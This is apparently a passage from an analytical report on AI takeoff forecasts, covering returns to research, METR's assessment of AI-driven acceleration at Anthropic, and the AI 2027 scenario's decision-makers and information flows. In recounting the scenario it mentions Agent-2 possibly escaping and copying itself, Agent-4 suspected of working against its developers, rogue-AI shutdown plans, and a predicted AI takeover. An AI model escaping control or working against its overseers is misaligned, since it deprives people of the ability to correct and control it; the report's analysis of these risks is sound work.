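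The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate rests on better data. But adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

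The choice matters to the forecast because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that exception fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then start an explosion.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that compute is important for experiments, and their multipliers already include a large penalty for limited compute. They think the penalty is smaller than critics suppose, partly because AI companies pay their top researchers so much. High pay is good evidence that talent matters at a company with thousands of researchers, but weaker evidence about a company with the equivalent of millions.

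A better reply is that AIs could be better researchers than humans. Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally able, so their estimates don't cover an AI with better research taste than any human. Their second version does include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but they hold it constant, so it drops out of their estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland in effect expect AIs to raise this factor. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments.

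Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but small experiments may reveal little about which methods work at the largest scales. The compute objection is the one most likely to rule out a one-year takeoff, but the data so far are too poor to tell whether it does.

### Diminishing returns

Even with enough chips, each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The returns to research effort, r, measure how quickly the difficulty grows. Davidson calls a version of this the crucial empirical question in whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI has automated the research.

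Once AIs do all the research, each improvement in them makes the next round of research more productive. If r is 2, doubling total research effort doubles the value of AI labour twice, to four times what it was. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but the AIs are four times as productive, so they finish it in half the time. If r is 0.5, AI labour becomes only 1.4 times as valuable, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, slows when r is below 1, and keeps a steady pace when r is 1.

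Chan and colleagues turned this into calendar time. They used estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for the research group Epoch AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They assumed that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months when AIs take over the research, that r stays the same, and that nothing else slows progress. Progress would then be ten times faster after about 17 months.

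The table applies the same reasoning to the disputed values. It comes from a separate calculation that assumes doubling the workforce doubles the research done. The calculation leaves out any sudden jump in speed when AIs take over the research, so the differences between rows are more informative than the times themselves.

| r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
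|---|---|---|
| 4 (implied by the supplement) | 10 months | 22-fold |
| 2 (Davidson, 2022) | 14 months | 100-fold |
| 1.2 (Davidson, 2025) | 37 months | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1 or less | never | |

Lowering r from 4 to 2 makes little difference to the timing, but a further drop to 1.2 makes a large one. With a low r, software also has to improve far more before progress becomes very fast. Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of AI automation, assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than today. With an r of 1.2, progress would be less than five times faster by the time software reached that ceiling. Davidson's earlier model sets the ceiling at a trillion times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low.

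GATE's takeoff is also slower because it makes software research depend on how much of the world's output people invest in it, whereas Davidson's model lets more efficient AI go straight back into research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data. If it starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 before software has become ten times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that these limits are real but expect r to stay well above 1.

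Most published estimates are closer to Davidson's figure than to the supplement's 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a higher range of 1 to 4, which reaches the supplement's figure only at its upper end, and conclude that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists these alongside Epoch AI's estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

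Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the gap to what the estimates count as improvement. Davidson mainly measures efficiency, for example how much less compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match an AI from 2015. One could also measure how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match an AI from 2025. That number could be far larger, because old methods may never acquire some of the new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the old methods to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without catching up with the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his efficiency-based estimate to allow for new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is too little.

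They are probably right that efficiency alone misses something. But their argument doesn't give a particular number, and nobody can run 2015's algorithms with enough compute to measure one. Their figure of 4 comes from a guess about how many years people would need to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

The published estimates of r may also be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and that some software improvements work well only on large training runs. Tadepalli cites an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The experiment accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If much of past progress needed growing training runs, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.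 But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson gave a 50% chance that full automation would fit three years of normal AI progress into one. In their own median forecast, 118 years of human-only progress fit into about one. The units differ, because normal progress includes extra chips and each later human-only year achieves less, but no plausible conversion would close the gap. A one-year takeoff needs an r near the top of the published range, or some other source of speed. An r of 1.2 still allows acceleration, but probably over several years.

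### The 2026 models

The calculations above treat progress as a smooth curve and AI labour as a single quantity. Two papers from 2026 drop these simplifications, one by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford and one by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the usual equation, in which an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to some power of its current ability. If the power is above 1, ability becomes infinite on a definite date. But Ord points out that real improvement happens in rounds, because a company has to build each AI before that AI can help build the next. The length of a round is the "generation time". Each round adds only a finite amount, so ability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it.

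AI can improve without limit in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero fast enough. Rounds of six months, three months, six weeks and so on, each half as long as the last, would all be over within a year. Rounds of a year, a half, a third and a quarter of a year also shrink towards zero, but the series would never end. The size of each improvement matters much less. Even a small fixed gain per round is enough if the rounds shrink fast enough, but no gain is large enough if every round takes the same time.

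Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens each generation, settle into a fast but steady exponential once generations can get no shorter, and finally level off. This counts against the most extreme ideas of an intelligence explosion, but a one-year takeoff does not require infinite growth. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speedup would already produce as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

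A more practical objection is that the supplement's model leaves out the time needed to train new AI systems. Chan and colleagues report that training runs for leading models can take three months or more. Only about four runs of that length fit into a year, and the supplement's final step is shorter than one of them. A one-year takeoff therefore needs either much faster training or large gains from improving existing models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either could go.

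Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AIs can do, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Capability gains alone would spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

In the model, Amdahl's law applies in full if research tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. Suppose that AIs can do 90% of the tasks and that AI labour is unlimited. Without substitution, Tadepalli's formula limits research to ten times what people could do alone. At the paper's central value for substitution, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others. Newman's objection is therefore strongest if every research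 task is indispensable.

An explosion can sustain itself only if each kind of progress has returns above 1, a threshold much like the one for r. AI has recently become about 2.5 times more efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Tadepalli estimated the returns to efficiency as the ratio of the logarithms of these rates, which is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

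Tadepalli measured capability by the length of tasks that AIs can complete, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If the mix of task lengths in AI research resembles METR's, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the growth that came from more compute, Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

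Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The ranges for the inputs are rough choices, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

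This partly supports both sides of the dispute over r. Kokotajlo and Lifland have reason to think that counting new abilities gives a higher r. But in Tadepalli's model the slower kind of progress limits the overall pace, so high returns to capability cannot make up for low returns to efficiency.

However, the model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could make an explosion less likely. The model also leaves out much of what drives the supplement's forecast. In the model, AIs never automate all of the research, and an AI that chooses experiments better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker. Tadepalli says that the model therefore excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. The model tests whether a takeoff could begin in the way recent trends suggest, but it is little help in judging the supplement's rise from 25x to 250x.

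In these models, takeoff could happen within months if r is well above 1, AI labour can make up for scarce experiments, and rounds of improvement become much shorter than today's training runs. If r is only slightly above 1, or the rounds stay long, the same progress would take years. Acceleration never becomes self-sustaining if returns to efficiency stay below 1, or if frontier experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. In either case, AI could still make research several times faster for a while, but the speedup would stop growing.

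### What measurement could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts that AI companies already know or could find out. The most valuable fact to learn is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. When the simulations are grouped by how quickly this cost falls, an explosion occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth and none of the slowest fifth.

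Records of how companies divide their compute between research and training would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their spending among human researchers, experiments and AI labour, which would give better estimates of r. Companies could test directly how often a method that works best in small experiments also works best in large ones. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, which would show whether AI is shortening the rounds.

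Other questions can't be answered until takeoff is under way. Before an AI with research taste far above the human range exists, nobody can measure that taste or learn how well the AI's skill carries over to biology or business. The limit on software efficiency is also unknown.

Even good measurements of current progress would have limits, because whether growth runs away depends on how returns behave at levels of ability that no AI has reached. A shortfall at one level can also be made up at another. Ord describes an AI whose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, but three months of data could not show whether the pattern would continue.

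## What do measurements of AI research since 2025 say about the forecast?

After publishing AI 2027, its forecasters delayed their predicted start of takeoff by several years, then reversed most of that delay during 2026. The evidence on how long takeoff would last has changed much less. Researchers can measure how much today's AIs speed up research, but most of the acceleration in the supplement begins once an AI can replace a company's best researchers, and no company is known to have such an AI.

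### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its separate models of timing and takeoff with a single three-stage model, the AI Futures Model.

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The model dates it by extending METR's measurements of how long a coding task AIs can complete. It then adjusts for changes in the growth of chips and staff, and for the help AI already gives researchers.
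2. **Automating research taste.** This stage runs from the AC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It goes faster if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if the AIs already have good taste when the AC arrives, or if their taste improves quickly.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AIs now do all the research. In some simulations they reach superintelligence (ASI) within months, while in others progress fizzles out until the company gets more chips.

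The new milestones are easier to reach than the supplement's. An AC can be less efficient than a superhuman coder (SC). The new SAR only has to match the company's best researchers, while the supplement's also had to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

With median settings, one version of the old timing model predicted an SC in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031, about five years later. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the SC exists. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and a bug had exaggerated the speedup from intermediate AIs. Revised settings, slower expected growth in chips and staff, and accounting for the compute needed to run experiments each added about a year. The delay was just over three years when measured from another version of the old model,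 which predicted September 2028. Most of the delay therefore came from corrections to the model, and relatively little from disappointing progress in AI.

The takeoff forecast also became slower. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow the AC within a year and a 43% chance that it would follow within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, and because a company with abundant AI labour could favour research that needs fewer experiments. The supplement, which measured takeoff from an SC, had put a takeoff of about a year in the middle of its forecast. Measured the same way, the later forecast gave it a 38% chance.

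In this model, an early start makes a fast takeoff more likely. The feedback loop was at least as strong as the supplement's in 17% of all simulations, and in about 35% of those that reached an SC in 2027. Kokotajlo was unsure that this link is real, because a late takeoff would begin with far more chips, which might make it extremely fast. He also trusted the model less on takeoff than on timing, and expected little new evidence in 2026 about takeoff speed.

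### Grading the scenario and revising the dates

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened. It estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90% in August.

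The results behind this average vary widely. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The speedup of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

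If events kept to 65% of the forecast pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff changed those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. But both calculations only stretch the scenario's timeline, and progress in 2025 cannot show whether the same delay would apply once AIs do the research. Kokotajlo's separate median estimate for the length of takeoff was still about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

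Their dates for the AC, meanwhile, moved earlier twice in 2026.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the AC | Lifland's median for the AC |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. They now thought the length of task AIs can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the task length required for an AC from three years to one.

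In August they added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the gain's doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an AC at 20x. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts an AC in May 2028.

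These dates are sensitive to the choice of model. Thomas Kwa found that one setting in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially, could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes a smaller model that Kwa built with deliberately cautious assumptions. It doesn't model research taste separately, so Kwa offers it as a forecast of when takeoff starts, not of how long it lasts.

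### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had already been measuring AI systems from outside, but for this study its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

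METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

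METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and to avoid helping other developers, it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full report, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for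 attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The redactions also cover METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, which matters most for the length of takeoff.

Anthropic itself had been more cautious, saying publicly in August that AI was speeding up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Whether the figure has reached 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold if AI plausibly caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have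 crossed the threshold.

### From a doubling to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted the report's estimates into a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same number. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its share is a factor of 1.8 assuming the effects add, or 1.74 assuming they multiply.

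They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. But the scenario's speedups are for algorithms alone, while the 1.7x covers all progress, so the two aren't directly comparable. Algorithms account for about half of progress, so the threefold speedup that Agent-2 brings by January 2027 would double the overall pace. By this rough conversion, the real speedup in November 2026 was about level with the scenario's. Either way, it had arrived much sooner than the forecasters expected. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

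All of the update's authors now thought that an SAR would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Before the report, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They compared several methods:

| Method | Predicted date of the SAR |
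|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AIs' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

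The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. The February date also comes from the small share of simulations that had predicted such a large speedup, and it moved later when the forecasters kept only those that also matched an estimated 1.2x speedup in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not firmly explain why their model had been wrong. They also use the easier version of SAR.

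Other forecasters disagreed about how fast AI would progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued for a slow takeoff, predicted very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

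### Why 1.7x progress needs more than 1.7x productivity

Speeding up progress 1.7x would take much more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on things other than researchers' work.

Cotra estimates how much more productive labour must become for overall progress to double. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate in this case, so better software has to supply all the extra progress and must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, the speedup in software is the square root of the speedup in labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the software speedup, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive.

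Even that would not sustain the faster pace. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, while the company still hires people at the old rate. AI has to provide a growing boost just to keep progress steady, so Cotra estimates the current boost to labour at about 10x. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually add less, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person.

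The same reasoning applies to the 1.7x figure. If software normally provides half of all progress, it must improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, because the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. Squaring 2.4 gives a labour speedup of nearly 6x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If staff were only 1.7 times as productive, software would improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress would be 15% faster.

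### Doubts about the speedup

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12x, close to Cotra's 10x. That is weak confirmation, because people have often misjudged how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, developers overestimated the benefit. METR (2026), reviewing a previous Anthropic risk report in May, concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

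More direct measurements have given much lower numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast on average. In a study published in February, METR had found speedups of only 1.04x to 1.2x for software developers, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Counting output also has problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, but METR concluded in a July note only that individual researchers' uplift was plausibly above 2x.

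Self-reports may still be useful for measuring growth. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out that Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If people exaggerate by a constant amount, the trend can be right even when the estimates are too high. But employees may exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows.

METR's estimate of a doubling does not depend on such surveys, so sceptics have concentrated on the benchmark trend and its cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, offers an explanation for the faster trend other than AI assistance. OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have been getting the same one-off benefit from large-scale reasoning training, only later.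 If AI assistance were the cause, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace, but each company had sped up only once.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. In April, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But that finding predates METR's investigation, so it doesn't rule out that AI's contribution has grown since then.

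dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by more moderate acceleration. On this reading, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to argue that there was only a jump, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes, but public readers have only a few points with which to separate a jump from a steeper trend.

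The sceptics' explanation is plausible for the start of the acceleration, when METR also thought other factors played a role. The public can't judge whether AI now causes most of it without evidence that Anthropic has not released. The case for a substantial speedup is good, but the 80% share and the 1.7x figure that depends on it are still guesses, made by people who saw more evidence than the public can.

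### What the speedup implies for the length of takeoff

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation of AI research, and with it the start of takeoff, will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson now thinks that better AIs add much more research labour than expected. There is weaker evidence that extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. A doubling without faster growth in compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps, but it doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will eventually cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

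Davidson also points out that there is still a case for an explosion even if AI did not cause the faster progress. Each unit of research effort may then be producing more improvement than before, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. That would not follow if the company had just hired faster or run more experiments. A one-off gain from reasoning training would also be a poor guide to later returns.

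The measured speedup is still far below the range that determines the supplement's one-year result. The supplement's multipliers apply to software alone, so they should be compared with the rough figure of 2.4x derived above. That is about half of the 5x assumed for a superhuman coder and a tenth of the 25x assumed for an SAR. Today's data are equally consistent with a speedup that continues to 250x and one that stops at 25x, which would mean a takeoff of about five years.

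Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kokotajlo had worried about this in December 2025, because longer test tasks cost far more to build and to try out on people. If METR had to stop measuring task lengths by 2027, outsiders might not be able to tell steady exponential growth from the start of a runaway acceleration.

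## Who makes each decision in the scenario, and when does everyone else find out?

In the real world, outsiders who want to measure AI progress depend on what companies choose to publish. In *AI 2027*, outsiders don't even know for much of 2027 that OpenBrain's best models exist. A few hundred people at the company and in the executive branch know about the models, and a small number of them make nearly every important choice in both endings.

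The table lists the main choices. The last column names people who have a stake in each choice but no part in making it. The scenario's two endings split in October 2027.

| Date | Choice | Who makes it | Who has no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Keep Agent-2 inside the company | OpenBrain's leaders | Congress, allies, the public |
| February 2027 | Leave OpenBrain in private hands, with stricter security | The President, advised by tech industry leaders | Congress, allies, the public |
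| July 2027 | Impose no new regulation to slow OpenBrain | The President, in effect | Congress; rival companies ask and fail |
| August 2027 | Plan how to take over rivals' data centres, attack China's and handle a rogue AI | The White House and the Pentagon | Congress, rival companies, the public |
| October 2027 | Create the Oversight Committee | The White House and OpenBrain | Congress, the courts |
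| October 2027 | Race ending: keep using Agent-4. Slowdown ending: slow down and reassess | The Committee, by 6–4 in each case | Congress, the courts, allies, the public |
| November 2027 (race) | Turn down China's offer of a pause | The President, urged on by OpenBrain's leaders | Congress, allies, the public |
| November 2027 (slowdown) | Close five rivals' AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain | The President, in a deal with the rivals' leaders | Congress, the courts, the public |
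| November 2027 (slowdown) | Decide who may change the Spec, the AIs' written goals and rules | The Committee | Everyone else |
| December 2027 (slowdown) | Make no deal with China | The two governments | Congress, other countries |
| February 2028 (slowdown) | Try to defeat China instead of compromising | The President, after consulting advisers and the Committee | Congress, allies, the public |
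| March 2028 (slowdown) | Give both major parties equal AI help in the election | The Committee | Congress, the courts, voters |

Congress makes none of these choices, and no court rules on any of them. In a note to the February chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed, so speed is only part of the explanation. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because that branch is basically the only body that can still stop the company.

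### What insiders know before October

In January OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because the model might be able to escape and copy itself, and partly because the company wants it for research. Only 200 of OpenBrain's staff, 50 government officials and the Chinese spies among them know everything the model can do. The officials come from the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the US cybersecurity agency and the AI Safety Institute, and none of them works for Congress or the courts.

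OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government in February. A staffer draws up options for the President, ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President's advisers argue that nationalisation would ruin a successful company, and the President only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's existing contract with the Defense Department. After China steals the model, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent.

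By May the President and close advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, the first superhuman coder, and agree that human-level AI is probably imminent. During new security clearances, some employees who sympathise with AI safety are pushed out of OpenBrain for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Britain has an agreement to examine OpenBrain's models before deployment, but it covers only release to customers, not use inside the company. The British government therefore doesn't know about Agent-3, and neither does the European Union.

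In July, rival American companies realise they can no longer compete and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They are too late, because OpenBrain already has the President's support. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model a week before release, and one finds that, with some retraining, it can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The release goes ahead, and the model resists misuse as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers.

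The White House spends August preparing for emergencies. It could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' data centres if America's lead is in danger. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. A smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats outline an arms-control treaty for AI, but China's overtures lead nowhere.

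The Five Eyes countries, America's closest intelligence allies, finally get limited access to Agent-3. By then, China's leaders know more than these allies do. They learn how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4 before the Americans catch China's last spy. China hears about Agent-4 about two months before Congress does.

### What everyone else does after the leak

The public learns from a leak to the *New York Times* in October that Agent-4 exists and that OpenBrain's own researchers suspect it of working against them. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. One in five Americans names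 AI as the country's most important problem.

All this affects the outcome only through the people who already have control. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the Committee members' own fears persuade a majority to slow down, but in the race ending the same pressure is not enough. The only legislation the story shows Congress passing is a few payments for displaced workers, like those it made during the COVID pandemic. When China offers major concessions in November of the race ending, the American public mostly supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop while they are winning, and the President sides with them.

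Congress, most allies and the public learn about Agent-4 because one person leaks a memo. Nothing in the story suggests that OpenBrain or the White House planned to tell them. Without the leak, the public might not have seen a comparable model until mid-2028, when OpenBrain releases Agent-5 in the race ending, about six months after superintelligence arrives.

### How much time each group has

The table shows how much warning each group gets before superintelligence arrives, in December 2027 (race) or April 2028 (slowdown).

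| Group | What it learns about | Date | Months left, race ending | Months left, slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's inner circle | Agent-3 | March 2027 | 9 | 13 |
| The President and close advisers | Agent-3 | By May 2027 | 7 | 11 |
| The public | Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | 5 | 9 |
| China's leaders | Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4 | By August 2027 | 4 | 8 |
| Five Eyes allies | Agent-3, with limited access | August 2027 | 4 | 8 |
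| Congress, other allies and the public | Agent-4 | October 2027 | 2 | 6 |

In the race ending, insiders have nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The public learns about Agent-4, the system that matters most, about two months before superintelligence. Someone who took OpenBrain's July announcement seriously would have had five months' warning. But Agent-3-mini, the model released that month, is weaker than one the company had been using since March, and the public learns nothing from its release about the suspicions surrounding Agent-4.

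Outsiders have even less time to influence the vote on Agent-4. They have a few weeks at most, because the Committee votes in October, the same month as the leak. Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. If Congress scheduled a hearing a month ahead, OpenBrain would make about four years of progress before the hearing took place.

The slowdown adds four months, all of them after the leak. This triples the time outsiders have, while insiders' time grows by less than half. Yet the only new decision-makers to join during those months are the leaders of the rival companies. The public learns that superintelligence exists in May 2028, a month after it arrives. In September the Vice President, who is running for President, describes the Committee to voters only as a group of national security experts and technocrats. When the opposing candidate proposes putting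 the AIs under congressional control, the Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow.

Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that if AI develops this fast, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, so the outcome will depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how strongly ordinary employees object. Employees have some influence in the scenario. Their protests save the CEO's job in October, and Congress and the public learn about Agent-4 because of a whistleblower. Alexander also thinks involving even a few more people could help a lot. If companies had to publish their arguments that a system is safe, hundreds of people could check them instead of tens.

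### A committee of company and state

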